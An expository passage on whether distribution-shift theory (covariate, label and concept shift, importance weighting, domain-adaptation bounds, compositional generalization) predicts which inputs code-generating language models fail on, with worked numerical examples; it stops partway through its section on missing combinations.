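# Does the theory of distribution shift predict which inputs a code-generating model will fail on?

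## Distribution shift and code generators

A code generator is a language model that writes a program from a prompt, which can be a task description, some examples, or existing code. Developers train it on one body of text and code, but people use it on requests that may look quite different. Statisticians call such a difference a distribution shift. Since about 2000, they have classified these shifts and proved what a model can and cannot be guaranteed to do under some of them. The question is whether that theory predicts which inputs a code generator will fail on.

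Suppose a model's training programs sort lists in thousands of places and filter lists in thousands of others, but never do both to the same data. A user then asks for a function that removes the negative numbers from a list and sorts the rest. Will the model combine these two familiar operations correctly?

One view is that models fail where training data are thin, so they are likely to fail on a request unlike any in training. A second is that a model may have plenty of data on each part of a program and still fail because training never combined those parts. A third is that failure depends on the task's difficulty, so models get short, simple programs right even when the combination is new, but get long, intricate ones wrong even when similar programs were in training. The first two views give reason to worry about the filtered and sorted list, while the third gives very little.

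### Three kinds of shift

A distribution assigns a probability to everything that can occur. Let x be an input and y an output, and let P stand for the probabilities in training and Q for those in use. The probability that an input and an output occur together can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

The joint distribution of inputs x and outputs y can be factored as P(x)P(y|x) or as P(y)P(x|y). P(x) is the frequency of each input, and P(y|x) is the distribution of outputs given the input. P(y) is the frequency of each output, and P(x|y) is the distribution of inputs given the output. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) derives the standard kinds of shift from these two factorizations by holding one factor fixed and letting the other change.

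In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs (covariates) changes, P(x) ≠ Q(x), while the distribution of outputs for a given input stays the same, P(y|x) = Q(y|x). In the opening chapter of Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues' *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), Amos Storkey gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily but leaves the risk associated with a given habit unchanged. A code generator undergoes covariate shift when its training requests came mostly from web developers and a biology laboratory starts to use it, because the mix of requests changes while the correct program for each request stays the same. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) includes a small test of this kind, in which a language model learned to build binary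 search trees (branching structures that keep items in order) and then had to build trees with a different degree of lopsidedness. The rule for building them was unchanged, and the trained model outperformed the untrained one at every degree tested.

In label shift, the frequency of the outputs changes, P(y) ≠ Q(y), while the distribution of inputs for a given output stays the same, P(x|y) = Q(x|y). *A unified view of label shift estimation* uses the common example of diagnosis. A pandemic makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms, so a cough is now more likely to be a sign of that disease. Something similar happens if a firm's staff want database queries far more often than the people behind the training data did, but describe any given query in the same words. "Get last month's orders" could call for a query or for a script that reads a file, and at this firm the query is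 now the better guess.

In concept shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same, P(x) = Q(x), but the correct output for a given input changes, P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x). Kouw and Loog give the example of a system that predicts whether flu patients will recover or suffer complications, after doctors have widened the definition of a complication. A new version of a programming language can also cause concept shift. The line "print total" ran in Python 2 but is a syntax error in Python 3, so the same request needs a different program after the switch.

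The terms for distribution shift developed piecemeal. "Covariate shift" goes back to *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000), which dealt with sample surveys and designed experiments, where the people or cases observed differ from the population of interest. The 2009 book treated covariate shift as one kind of dataset shift, meaning any difference between the joint distributions in training and in use. Storkey's chapter lists six forms of dataset shift, including biased sampling and changes in how quantities are measured. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder et al., 2012) found that papers used "covariate shift" inconsistently. Several used it for cases in which P(y|x) stays fixed, and at least one used it for cases in which P(y|x) changes.

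Moreno-Torres and colleagues define covariate shift as possible only where inputs cause outputs, and label shift, which they call prior probability shift, as possible only where outputs cause inputs. Kouw and Loog leave out this causal condition, as do the formulas above. "Concept drift" is an older name for concept shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered cases in which P(x) and P(y|x) change together impossible to solve at the time. Code can be even harder to fit into these categories, since one prompt usually has many correct programs.

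Two more terms describe how far apart P and Q are. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives non-zero probability. The density ratio, q(x)/p(x), is how many times more likely an input is in use than in training. If one in a thousand training requests concerns dates, but one in ten requests in use does, the ratio for those requests is 100. The ratio is infinite for inputs that occur in use but are outside the support of P.

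The density ratio can also be unbounded inside the support of the training distribution, as *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows. In its example, the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the inputs in use have density −log x. Training covers the whole interval, but the ratio grows without limit as x approaches 0. Many theorems about covariate shift assume that the ratio is bounded.

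### Prompts, programs and tests

For a code generator, x is the prompt and y is the program. The loss, which measures how bad an output is, equals 1 if the program fails any of its tests and 0 otherwise. The risk is the average loss over a distribution, so the risk under Q is the share of programs that fail in use.

Before researchers used tests to judge generated programs, they scored how much a program's text overlapped with a reference solution. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's early code generator Codex, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued against this method because many different programs compute the same function. On their own problems, overlap scores did not cleanly separate right programs from wrong ones. But tests are also limited. HumanEval, the benchmark released with Codex, has 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each,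 so "correct" there means only that a program passed about eight tests.

A code generator also draws its programs at random, and may fail a prompt on one draw and solve it on the next. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. To estimate it for one problem, they sample n programs, where n is at least k, count the number c that pass, and compute

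pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of k-sized selections that contain no passing program. The benchmark score is the average over all problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works through a case in which 50 of 200 samples pass: pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 about 0.94. That second figure is in fact what the tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.25)^10 yields. The formula itself gives 0.95, and Chen and colleagues warn that the shortcut is biased.

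A claim that a model fails on some input is incomplete without k, the number of attempts. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. For three of the problems, Chen and colleagues report that a single sample passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Even on the last, which most people would say the model fails, a hundred independent samples would include a passing program about 39% of the time.

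### Which training distribution?

Distribution shift is defined relative to a single training distribution P, but code generators have several. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. In fine-tuning, developers continue training it on a narrower set, such as code alone or worked examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes programs, a computer runs them against tests, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of output that pass.

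Codex shows the older and simpler pattern. Its developers fine-tuned GPT-3, a general language model, on 159 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories. To their surprise, starting from GPT-3 gave no better results than training from scratch, although training converged faster. They suggested that the fine-tuning set was so large that the earlier training made little difference. The GitHub files are therefore a reasonable choice for P. Further fine-tuning on standalone functions, which are much closer in form to the HumanEval problems, raised the single-sample score from 28.8% to 37.7%.

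Newer models are trained in several stages on different data, so it is harder to choose which distribution to treat as the training distribution. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes pre-training on more than 30 trillion tokens (word fragments) from the web, code and synthetic text. The smaller model, XS.2, then went through two rounds of 100 billion tokens each to accustom it to long inputs. Stages of imitation learning followed, and then reinforcement learning. Poolside also tuned the proportions of its sources, so even the pre-training distribution is partly a design decision. For reinforcement learning, the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a large collection of coding tasks, most of them "naturally well-suited" to checking by execution, with unit tests written by other models and selected by majority vote. At this stage the developers choose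 the prompts but the model writes the programs, so the distribution of programs changes as the model learns.

A request may thus be rare in one training stage and common in another. If fine-tuning contains no sorted, filtered lists but pre-training contains a million, it is unclear whether the combination of sorting and filtering lies within the support of "the training data". Pooling the stages would require weighting them, because a token of web text and a reward in reinforcement learning do not affect a model equally, and the definition of P does not specify the weights.

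Outsiders cannot compute the density ratio for leading models because they don't know p(x), the distribution of the training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose, and the average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Training data was among the topics on which the companies were most opaque, and none of them adequately disclosed how much its training data overlap with the tests it reports. Researchers who want to know exactly what was missing from training have to control the training data themselves, which usually means working with small models.

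### Primitives, compositions and held-out regions

Almost no long prompt appears word for word in the training data, so calling a prompt "never seen in training" means little without a rule for which prompts count as the same. A natural way to group programming prompts is by the operations they require. A primitive is an elementary operation, such as sort or filter; some papers call it a module. A composition joins primitives so that one can use the output of another, as in f(g(x)).

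The number of possible compositions grows quickly with the number of primitives and the length of the chain. Ten primitives in chains of three give 1,000 sequences, and twenty in chains of five give 3.2 million. Training data can include every primitive many times and still miss nearly all the ways to join them.

*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) defines two measures that show the gap. Position-wise coverage is the share of training sequences that have a given primitive at a given position. Pair-wise coverage is the share of neighbouring pairs in which one given primitive follows another. For the filtered and sorted list, position-wise coverage can be high, with filter often first and sort often second, while pair-wise coverage of filter followed by sort is zero. The paper's method builds training and test sets that differ by a chosen amount on either measure,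 from no shift to the largest possible shift.

Researchers create a held-out region by excluding a whole class of programs from training and keeping it for the test. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) uses one test set that resembles the training tasks and another that requires programs of the form f(g(x)), which combine concepts in new ways. All the models compared scored nearly perfectly on the familiar set, so a low score on the new compositions cannot come from a general failure to learn the tasks. Success on unseen compositions of familiar primitives is called compositional generalization.

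In the taxonomy, a held-out region is an extreme covariate shift. The right programs for a given prompt stay the same, but Q puts weight where P has none, so the density ratio there is infinite. Holding out a region cleanly is hard because different sequences of primitives can compute the same function, which is called composition equivalence. For example, dropping the negative numbers and then sorting gives the same list as sorting and then dropping the negative numbers. An experimenter who removes only one of the two orders leaves the function itself in the training data.

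### Average error and single failures

In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) define two easily confused forecasting tasks for classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes. Both tasks start from a trained model and a batch of new inputs without answers. Accuracy estimation aims to find the share of the batch that the model gets right. Error detection aims to list the inputs it gets wrong, with as few false entries and omissions as possible. They call error detection the more challenging task. A perfect list of errors would also give the model's accuracy on the batch, but knowing the accuracy wouldn't show which inputs the model got wrong.

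The pass chances of the three HumanEval problems are 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Their average, about 0.36, is correct for the set but doesn't describe any of the three. Risk under Q is also an average, so a theorem that bounds it limits how many failures there will be but doesn't identify which inputs the model will fail on. A programmer with a particular request cares about whether the model will fail on that request.

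An average can be right even when the details are wrong, because the errors can cancel. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes this in image classifiers. A common method adjusts a model's confidence until its average matches the model's accuracy on labelled data, then uses average confidence to estimate accuracy on new data. When some classes are much larger than others, the adjusted average can match overall accuracy while confidence remains too high on the common classes and too low on the rare ones. Li and colleagues therefore adjust confidence separately for each class.

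For code generators, the single-input task divides further by when the prediction is made. *PIE* (2025), a paper on predicting the quality of generated text, separates predicting success on an input before the model has produced anything from judging an existing output. Predicting beforehand is harder, and it is what a theory of distribution shift would have to do, since P and Q describe inputs rather than the particular program the model generates. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) found that predictors of program correctness carried over from one benchmark to another largely because they identified problems on which the model tends to fail. The predictors had limited ability to distinguish good from bad programs written for the same problem.

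## First view: failure follows thin training data

Defenders of the first view think classical theory is enough to predict where a code generator will fail. A model learns about a region of inputs from the training examples in that region, so errors should be concentrated on inputs that are rare in training but common in use. The density ratio measures this mismatch, and under covariate shift an exact formula relates it to the risk.

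### Importance weighting

Let ℓ(x) be the chance that model f fails on input x. The risk in use is the average of ℓ(x) over Q. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) turns it into an average over the training distribution:

R_Q(f) = Σ q(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · ℓ(x) = E_P[w(x) ℓ(x)], where w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

E_P is the average over inputs drawn from P, and the density ratio w(x) serves as a weight. The formula depends on covariate shift because ℓ(x) has to be the same function in training and in use. After a concept shift, losses measured on old examples would be wrong.

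A developer can therefore estimate the failure rate in use without any solved examples from use, by testing the model on examples drawn from P that it did not train on and counting each one w(x) times. The developer can also train on the weighted loss, which gives the most weight to errors on the inputs that matter most in use. This method is called importance weighting, and Liu and colleagues credit it to Shimodaira's 2000 paper.

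The division by p(x) works only if p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is, as Liu and Ziebart (2017) state in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*. This means the support of Q must lie inside the support of P. No training example represents a request that falls outside the support of P, so the weighted average silently leaves out failures on such requests. Adil and Błasiok (2025) point out in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* that when the supports are disjoint, even someone who knows both densities exactly cannot estimate the average in use, because the examples carry no information about the function's values on the inputs that occur in use.

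### What a training example is worth

Inside the support the formula is exact, but an estimate from a finite sample can still be poor. The weights average 1, because E_P[w] = Σ p(x) · q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) = 1. What varies is how unequal they are. The usual measure is the chi-squared divergence, which is zero when P and Q are equal and grows as they separate:

χ²(Q‖P) = Σ (q(x) − p(x))² / p(x) = Σ q(x)²/p(x) − 2 Σ q(x) + Σ p(x) = E_P[w²] − 1

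So E_P[w²] = 1 + χ²(Q‖P). To see what this does to an estimate, suppose that the losses scatter around their mean with variance σ², independently of the weights. A weighted average of n training examples then has variance of about σ² E_P[w²]/n. An ordinary average of m examples from Q has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / E_P[w²]

This m is the effective sample size, the number of examples from use that n training examples are worth.

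If one kind of program makes up 3% of training data and 50% of use, its weight is 0.50/0.03, or about 16.7, and the weight of everything else is 0.50/0.97, or about 0.52. The average squared weight is 0.03 × 16.7² + 0.97 × 0.52², or about 8.6, so 10,000 training examples are equivalent to about 1,160 examples drawn from use. Most of this reduction comes from the rare kind, which has only 300 examples but half of the total weight in the estimate.

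The effective sample size drops quickly as the rare kind gets rarer, with its share of use fixed at 50% and the training set at 10,000 examples:

| Share of training | Examples | Weight of each | E_P[w²] | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 5 | 2.8 | 3,600 |
| 3% | 300 | 16.7 | 8.6 | 1,160 |
| 0.3% | 30 | 167 | 84 | 120 |
| 0.03% | 3 | 1,667 | 834 | 12 |
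| 0% | 0 | infinite | infinite | 0 |

The guarantee no longer holds in the last row, because the weighted average covers only the common kind, which is half of use. If the model passes every test on that half, the estimated risk is zero, but the true risk could be anything from 0 to 50%. Another million examples of the common kind would not narrow that range.

Guarantees for importance weighting on finite samples generally require E_P[w²] to be finite, and Liu and Ziebart remark that in practice it often isn't. A few examples, or even one, can then dominate the result. Adil and Błasiok prove a guarantee for estimating an average under a weaker condition. They discard examples whose estimated weight exceeds B. If the ratio exceeds B/4 on at most a share ε of the inputs in use, about B²/ε² training examples suffice for an error of order ε. Training data can therefore be arbitrarily thin for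 a small share of the inputs in use, because even total failure on them would add little to the average. This makes the guarantee less reassuring to a user whose request falls in that share than to someone who manages the service.

Developers also have to estimate the weights, commonly by training a classifier to tell apart equal numbers of inputs from training and from use. If the classifier gives probability s that x came from use, the weight is s/(1 − s). For the 3% kind, the right s is about 0.943, which gives back 16.7. The largest weights matter most but are the hardest to estimate, because a small error in s changes them a lot. For the 0.03% kind, the right s is about 0.9994, and a classifier that outputs 0.999 instead gives a weight of 999 rather than 1,667.

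### Why a shift need not cause failure

If the density ratio has an upper limit, the risk in use is at most that limit times the risk in training. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, derive this for squared error, and the weighting formula gives the same result for pass-or-fail loss. Suppose a model fails on 1% of requests drawn from the training distribution in the 3% example. Its failure rate in use is then at most 16.7%, which it reaches if it fails on a third of the rare programs and none of the common ones. If it fails on 1% of each kind, the rate in use is also 1%, and if it fails only on common programs, the rate is about 0.5%. P and Q are the same in all three cases, so knowing them isn't enough to tell which case holds.

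Shimodaira took this point further in 2000. A model is well specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true P(y|x) everywhere. For the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed output, that setting has the lowest expected loss at every input, so it remains the best setting however one weights the inputs. With enough data, ordinary unweighted training finds it, and importance weights only add variance. For example, if the true relation is a straight line and the model fits straight lines, examples with x between 0 and 1 are enough to predict at x = 10, although the estimate there is less precise. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (Wang, Deb and Mukherjee, 2025) describes the same extreme case. If the unknown function has a fixed number of parameters and the supports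 of the training and test inputs have the same dimension, all the training examples help, wherever they lie.

Importance weights matter when the model is misspecified, so that fitting some inputs means getting others wrong. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that is easy to put into numbers. Training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the right answer is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else. The model has a single adjustable cut-off, and it answers 1 below the cut-off and 0 above it. The best cut-off is 0.7, which gives wrong answers only for inputs above 0.9. If all requests in use come from that range, the model fails every time. Importance weighting gives training inputs below 0.9 zero weight, which moves the best cut-off to 1 and removes the errors.

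So covariate shift can cause failure but doesn't always, and how much harm it does depends on whether the model has learned the rule or only a local approximation to it. Large networks can represent far more than one cut-off, so Shimodaira's exception is more relevant to them. But it is hard to verify that a network can represent the right rule, and harder to verify that training found it. Reweighting is not a safe default either. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) describes pairs of tasks that look the same in the available data, where reweighting greatly improves the result in one task and badly damages it in the other.

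### The Ben-David bound

The density ratio compares P and Q at every single input, including differences that no model under consideration would be sensitive to. Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on one distribution can be expected to do well on another. Their best-known answer counts only the differences that matter to a given class of models. For any classifier h in a class H,

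R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ d_HΔH(P, Q) + λ

R_P(h) is the source error, the error rate on the training distribution.

The second term measures how much P and Q differ in the probability they assign to regions where two classifiers can disagree. Each pair of classifiers in H has a set A of inputs on which the two give different answers. The divergence d_HΔH is twice the largest gap between P(A) and Q(A) over all pairs.

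The last term, λ, is the smallest value of R_P(h) + R_Q(h) over all h in H. It is large if no classifier in H does well on both distributions.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so R_Q(h) is at most R_Q(h*) plus their rate of disagreement under Q. By the definition of the divergence, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement under P by at most ½ d_HΔH. They can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement under P is at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*). Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

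Developers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier from the right class to distinguish inputs in use from training inputs. This adds an error term that shrinks as the samples grow. They can't estimate λ without correct answers for some of the inputs in use. Redko and colleagues find a term like λ in most of the later bounds they survey, and describe it as the prior hardness of the adaptation problem.

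The theorem covers classifiers with two possible answers, but the three steps carry over to programs if two models "disagree" when their programs' outputs differ on at least one test. (Redko and colleagues also present a generalization, by Mansour and others, to any bounded loss that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, as this measure of disagreement does.) For a large code model, λ may be small, since one network can plausibly serve both web developers and biologists. The divergence can be large, however, because a richer class of models gives more sets A to compare, and models in a very flexible class can disagree on nearly any set. In the 3% example, A can be the rare kind itself, and half the divergence is then 0.50 − 0.03 = 0.47. With a source error of 1%, the bound is 48% plus λ, much weaker than the 16.7% from the density ratio. If the rare kind is missing from training,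 the density-ratio bound becomes infinite, while this one rises only to 51% plus λ, which still allows the model to fail on every program of the missing kind.

### What no learner can guarantee

Ben David, Lu and colleagues showed that a better bound could not do without either of the two main terms, the divergence and λ. They considered learners that see labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and three assumptions: covariate shift, a small divergence and a small λ. Assuming covariate shift and only one of the other two does not guarantee success. For every learner, there are cases that satisfy both assumptions and in which its error on Q is at least one half, with probability at least one half.

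The whole numbers from 1 to 100 show why. The model again chooses a cut-off, answering 1 below it and 0 from there on. Suppose training contains only the numbers up to 50, all with the answer 1, and use contains only the numbers from 51 to 100. The right answers in use might all be 1, which makes a cut-off of 101 perfect on both halves, or all 0, which makes a cut-off of 51 perfect. So λ is zero either way, and covariate shift holds because no number has two different answers. But the training data is the same in both cases. If the learner answers 1 on a share a of the upper half, its error is 1 − a in the first case and a in the second, so in one case the error is at least one half. The unmet condition is a small divergence between training and use. A class of programs held out of training creates the same problem, with that class in place of the upper half.

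A small divergence alone doesn't guarantee few errors in use either. Redko and colleagues describe an example in which training contains the odd numbers, with the answer 0, and use contains the even numbers, with the answer 1. Two cut-offs disagree on a run of consecutive numbers, which holds almost equally many odd and even ones, so P(A) and Q(A) never differ by more than 0.02. A model that always answers 0 is right on every training input but wrong on every input in use. Here λ is 1, because each additional correct answer on the even numbers adds a mistake on the odd ones.

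More data can be slow to help even in apparently easy cases. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner assumed that either "always 0" or "always 1" makes no errors in use, that the divergence is zero and that the density ratio is at most 2. Even then, the number of examples required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. With a million possible inputs, and the permitted error and chance of failure both set at 10%, their theorem rules out success with fewer than about 775 examples from the two distributions combined. Because the answers outside the support of Q can be anything, the learner has to find labelled inputs that also turn up in use, and these are rarely found when there are many possible inputs.

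These theorems support the first view, but less strongly than their name suggests. They show that for every learner there is some rule it fails to learn, but not that programming follows such rules. A programmer who has sorted numbers and filtered numbers thinks a filtered list is more likely to sort in the normal way than in a strange one, and a trained model may have a similar bias towards the ordinary answer. The theorems imply that any success on a held-out region must depend on such a bias as well as on the data.

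### Counting the examples nearby

Most positive results assume instead that nearby inputs have similar answers, so that an example also teaches something about its neighbours. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, built a measure of shift on this idea. Let B(x, r) be the ball of all inputs within distance r of x, and let Δ be the diameter of the whole input space. The pair (P, Q) has transfer exponent γ if, for some constant C above zero, for essentially every x that occurs in use and every r up to Δ,

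P(B(x, r)) ≥ C · Q(B(x, r)) · (r/Δ)^γ

The condition limits how fast training data may thin out, relative to use, in ever smaller balls around a point. If the density ratio has an upper limit, γ is 0. If part of the support of Q lies outside the support of P, some ball around a point there contains no training data, and γ is infinite. In an intermediate case, for example, use is spread evenly between −1 and 1, while the training density is proportional to |x|^γ and so falls to zero at the centre.

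For classification under covariate shift, the best achievable error in use, beyond the unavoidable part, is of the order of

(n_P^(d₀/(d₀ + γ/α)) + n_Q)^(−(β+1)/d₀), with d₀ = 2 + d/α

Here n_P and n_Q are the numbers of labelled examples from training and from use, and d is the dimension of the inputs in use. The smoothness α, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the probabilities of the answers change with distance, and β is larger the fewer inputs are close calls. Kpotufe and Martinet prove that no method beats this rate in the worst case and that a simple one attains it, namely a vote among the nearest labelled examples. (This d₀ is for inputs that cover their support fairly evenly. For less regular inputs it is larger by β.)

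The first term inside the bracket works like an effective sample size. With d = 1 and α = 1, d₀ is 3. Ignoring constants, 10,000 training examples are worth 10,000 examples from use if γ is 0, about 1,000 if γ is 1, and about 100 if γ is 3. As γ goes to infinity, they are worth about one, so a handful of examples from use can help more than any amount of training data.

The earlier formula is more pessimistic. In the example with training density |x|, which has γ = 1, E_P[w²] is infinite and the effective sample size is zero. Importance weighting requires examples at the centre, where there are almost none, while the nearest-neighbour method can use examples from either side. The Ben-David bound can be pessimistic too. If the training data fills a cube evenly and the inputs in use all lie on a flat slice through it, linear classifiers can separate the slice from most of the cube, so the divergence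 is large, and the density ratio doesn't exist. But γ is only 1, because training data surrounds every point of the slice. γ is also asymmetric, as a measure of transfer should be, and is infinite from the slice to the cube.

### Recent results

Xu and colleagues show that the usual assumption of a bounded density ratio fails even in ordinary cases. If training inputs follow an exponential distribution with density e^(−x) and inputs in use have density x e^(−x), the ratio is x, which has no upper limit. The damage is still small, because E_P[w²] is 2 and the effective sample size is therefore half the number of training examples. The same is true of the density −log x in the introduction. Xu and colleagues prove that when very large ratios are this rare in training, a model trained without weights still has a controlled error in use. In their simulations, such a model could even outperform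 one trained with the true weights.

When weights are needed, the method of Liu and colleagues first estimates a relative density ratio, which compares Q with a mixture of P and Q. With an equal mixture, this ratio equals 2w/(w + 1) and never exceeds 2, so it is easier to estimate than w, which can be very large. The method then caps the estimate and converts it back into w. For regression, the prediction of a number, the resulting weights give error rates close to the best possible if the average of w^m under P is finite for some m above 2 and unlabelled inputs are plentiful. These conditions cover many thinly sampled regions but not empty ones.

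Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, measures thinness directly by the average of p(x)^(−γ) over the inputs in use, which gives more weight to inputs where the training density is lower. The average may be finite for small γ and infinite for large γ, and γ* is the critical value where this changes. With n examples from training only, the squared error falls roughly as n to the power −min(γ*, r), where r = 2β/(2β + d) is the usual exponent without a shift and β now stands for smoothness. If γ* exceeds r, the shift raises the error only by a constant factor. Otherwise, the error falls more slowly as n grows. With β = 1 and d = 1, r is 2/3, and a γ* of 1/3 means that a model needs about the square of the usual number of examples to reach a given error, such as 100 million instead of 10,000. The theory also covers unbounded inputs, such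 as those with heavy tails, for which the transfer exponent is infinite and therefore uninformative.

Wang and colleagues study how well any method can estimate the unknown function at a single point x* when inputs in use lie on or near a surface of dimension d inside a training space of dimension D. If those inputs are close enough to the surface, n_P training examples are as useful as n_P^((2β+d)/(2β+D)) examples from use. For d = 2, D = 10 and smoothness β = 1, a million training examples are as useful as 100 examples from use. For β = 10, they are as useful as about 25,000, because a method can draw on more distant examples when the function is very smooth. As the inputs in use spread further from the surface, this formula changes to one that depends on their distance from it.

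### What the view predicts for code

The view predicts that code generators will fail more often on kinds of requests that are rare in training, such as those that need an obscure library. Models do make more mistakes with programming interfaces they have rarely seen, as a later section describes. The view also predicts that failures increase gradually as a kind of program becomes rarer, and that a few training examples of a rare kind help more than many of a common kind. If a kind is missing altogether, the theory's guarantee no longer holds, which is weaker than predicting failure. Experiments that mask one kind of program test what happens in that case. In its strict form, the view also predicts that a long and intricate program should cause little trouble if training contained plenty like it.

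The view's main weakness is that most of its theorems only put an upper limit on average error. In the 3% example, the theory allows any failure rate from about 0.5% to 16.7% in use. Even at the worst figure, only a third of the rare programs fail, and all the rare programs have the same weight of 16.7, so the calculation can't distinguish those that fail from those that pass. The weight also isn't quite the right quantity for a single request, because for a fixed model, q(x) affects how often a failure occurs in use but not whether the model fails on a given request. If a firm doubles its demand for date-handling programs, the density ratio for those requests doubles, but the model is no more likely to fail on any one of them.

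Defenders can reply that this objection applies to the older bounds and not to the local theory. Wang and colleagues give rates for the error at a single input x*, and in their setting training examples can help only if some of them lie in a small neighbourhood of x*. Kpotufe and Martinet's condition also concerns the balls around each point. On this reading, one should set aside the density ratio and count the training examples near each new request. A low count predicts failure on that request, which experiments can test.

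The reply is good, but it makes two assumptions that are doubtful for code. The first is that the model learns locally, as a nearest-neighbour method does. A model that has learned a general rule is closer to Shimodaira's well-specified case, where having little training data nearby does no harm. The second is that there is a distance under which nearby requests have similar answers. "Sort the list in ascending order" and "sort the list in descending order" differ by a few letters and need different programs, while two descriptions of the same task may share almost no words. The theorems take the distance as given, but the forecast depends on which distance is chosen. The request for a filtered and sorted list has thousands of close neighbours in training if distance depends on which operations a request needs, but none if it depends on which operations occur together.

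## Second view: failure follows missing combinations

Counting nearby examples doesn't settle which requests are near. Defenders of the second view look at structure instead of distance. Because a program consists of primitives combined in particular ways, they expect a model to handle a new program if the training data contained the program's primitives combined in similar ways. If a necessary combination is missing, they expect the model to fail, however much data it had on each primitive alone.

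### Counting what training can cover

Almost every whole program is new, so a model that could only handle programs from its training data would be nearly useless. For example, a language with 30 primitives, in which every program is a sequence of six, has 30⁶, or 729 million, possible programs, and 100,000 training examples cover at most 0.014% of them. But each program contains five neighbouring pairs of primitives, so the same examples can include each of the 900 ordered pairs hundreds of times.

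The same count works for smaller and larger pieces:

| Piece | Number of different pieces | Fewest programs that include them all | Average occurrences of each in 100,000 random programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single primitive | 30 | 5 | 20,000 |
| Primitive at a given position | 180 | 30 | 3,333 |
| Neighbouring pair | 900 | 180 | 556 |
| Run of three | 27,000 | 6,750 | 15 |
| Run of four | 810,000 | 270,000 | 0.37 |
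| Whole program | 729 million | 729 million | 0.0001 |

A random training set of this size almost certainly contains every run of three primitives, but only about 31% of the runs of four. A model that needs to have seen only the pairs in a program can handle all 729 million programs, but one that needs to have seen every run of four can handle only about 3% of them. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how long a run the model needs to have seen, which depends on how the primitives interact.

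### When the parts determine the whole

Ben David, Lu and colleagues could prove their impossibility theorems because the right answers in the untrained region could be anything. Theorems about composition remove that freedom by assuming that the target is built from parts. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, assume that it has the form

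f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K))

Each component function φ_k works on its own part of the input, z_k, and the composition function C joins the results. In the running example, z₁ and z₂ describe two simple shapes, φ₁ and φ₂ draw one shape each, and C lays one drawing over the other.

Training has compositional support if each z_k takes the same set of values in training as in use, even if the combinations in use are entirely new. A further condition, sufficient support, ensures that the training data is enough to learn what each component does. If one shape always hides part of the other, for example, no amount of data will show the hidden part. Formally, for every value of z_k, training must include enough different values of the other components that the derivatives of C with respect to component k, summed over those values, have full rank.

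Wiedemer and colleagues prove that any model that fits the training distribution perfectly is right on every combination in use if both conditions hold, the functions are smooth, the learner uses the correct composition function C, and its components match the true ones at a single starting point. In their experiments, only one of the two shapes varied freely in each training picture. An ordinary network had an R² of 0.95 on familiar kinds of picture but −0.50 over all combinations (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). A network with the composition function built in had at least 0.95 on both. When the researchers removed a range of positions for one shape from training, the errors appeared exactly in that range.

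Knowing C in advance is a strong assumption for code. Wiedemer and colleagues themselves say that in language the learner would have to discover how the parts combine.

A set of two-step programs shows what can go wrong in that case. The first step either adds one to every number in a list or doubles every number, and the second either sorts the result or sums it. The training data includes add-then-sort and double-then-sum, with inputs and final answers but not the list in between. All four operations therefore appear in training, but the programs add-then-sum and double-then-sort are held out.

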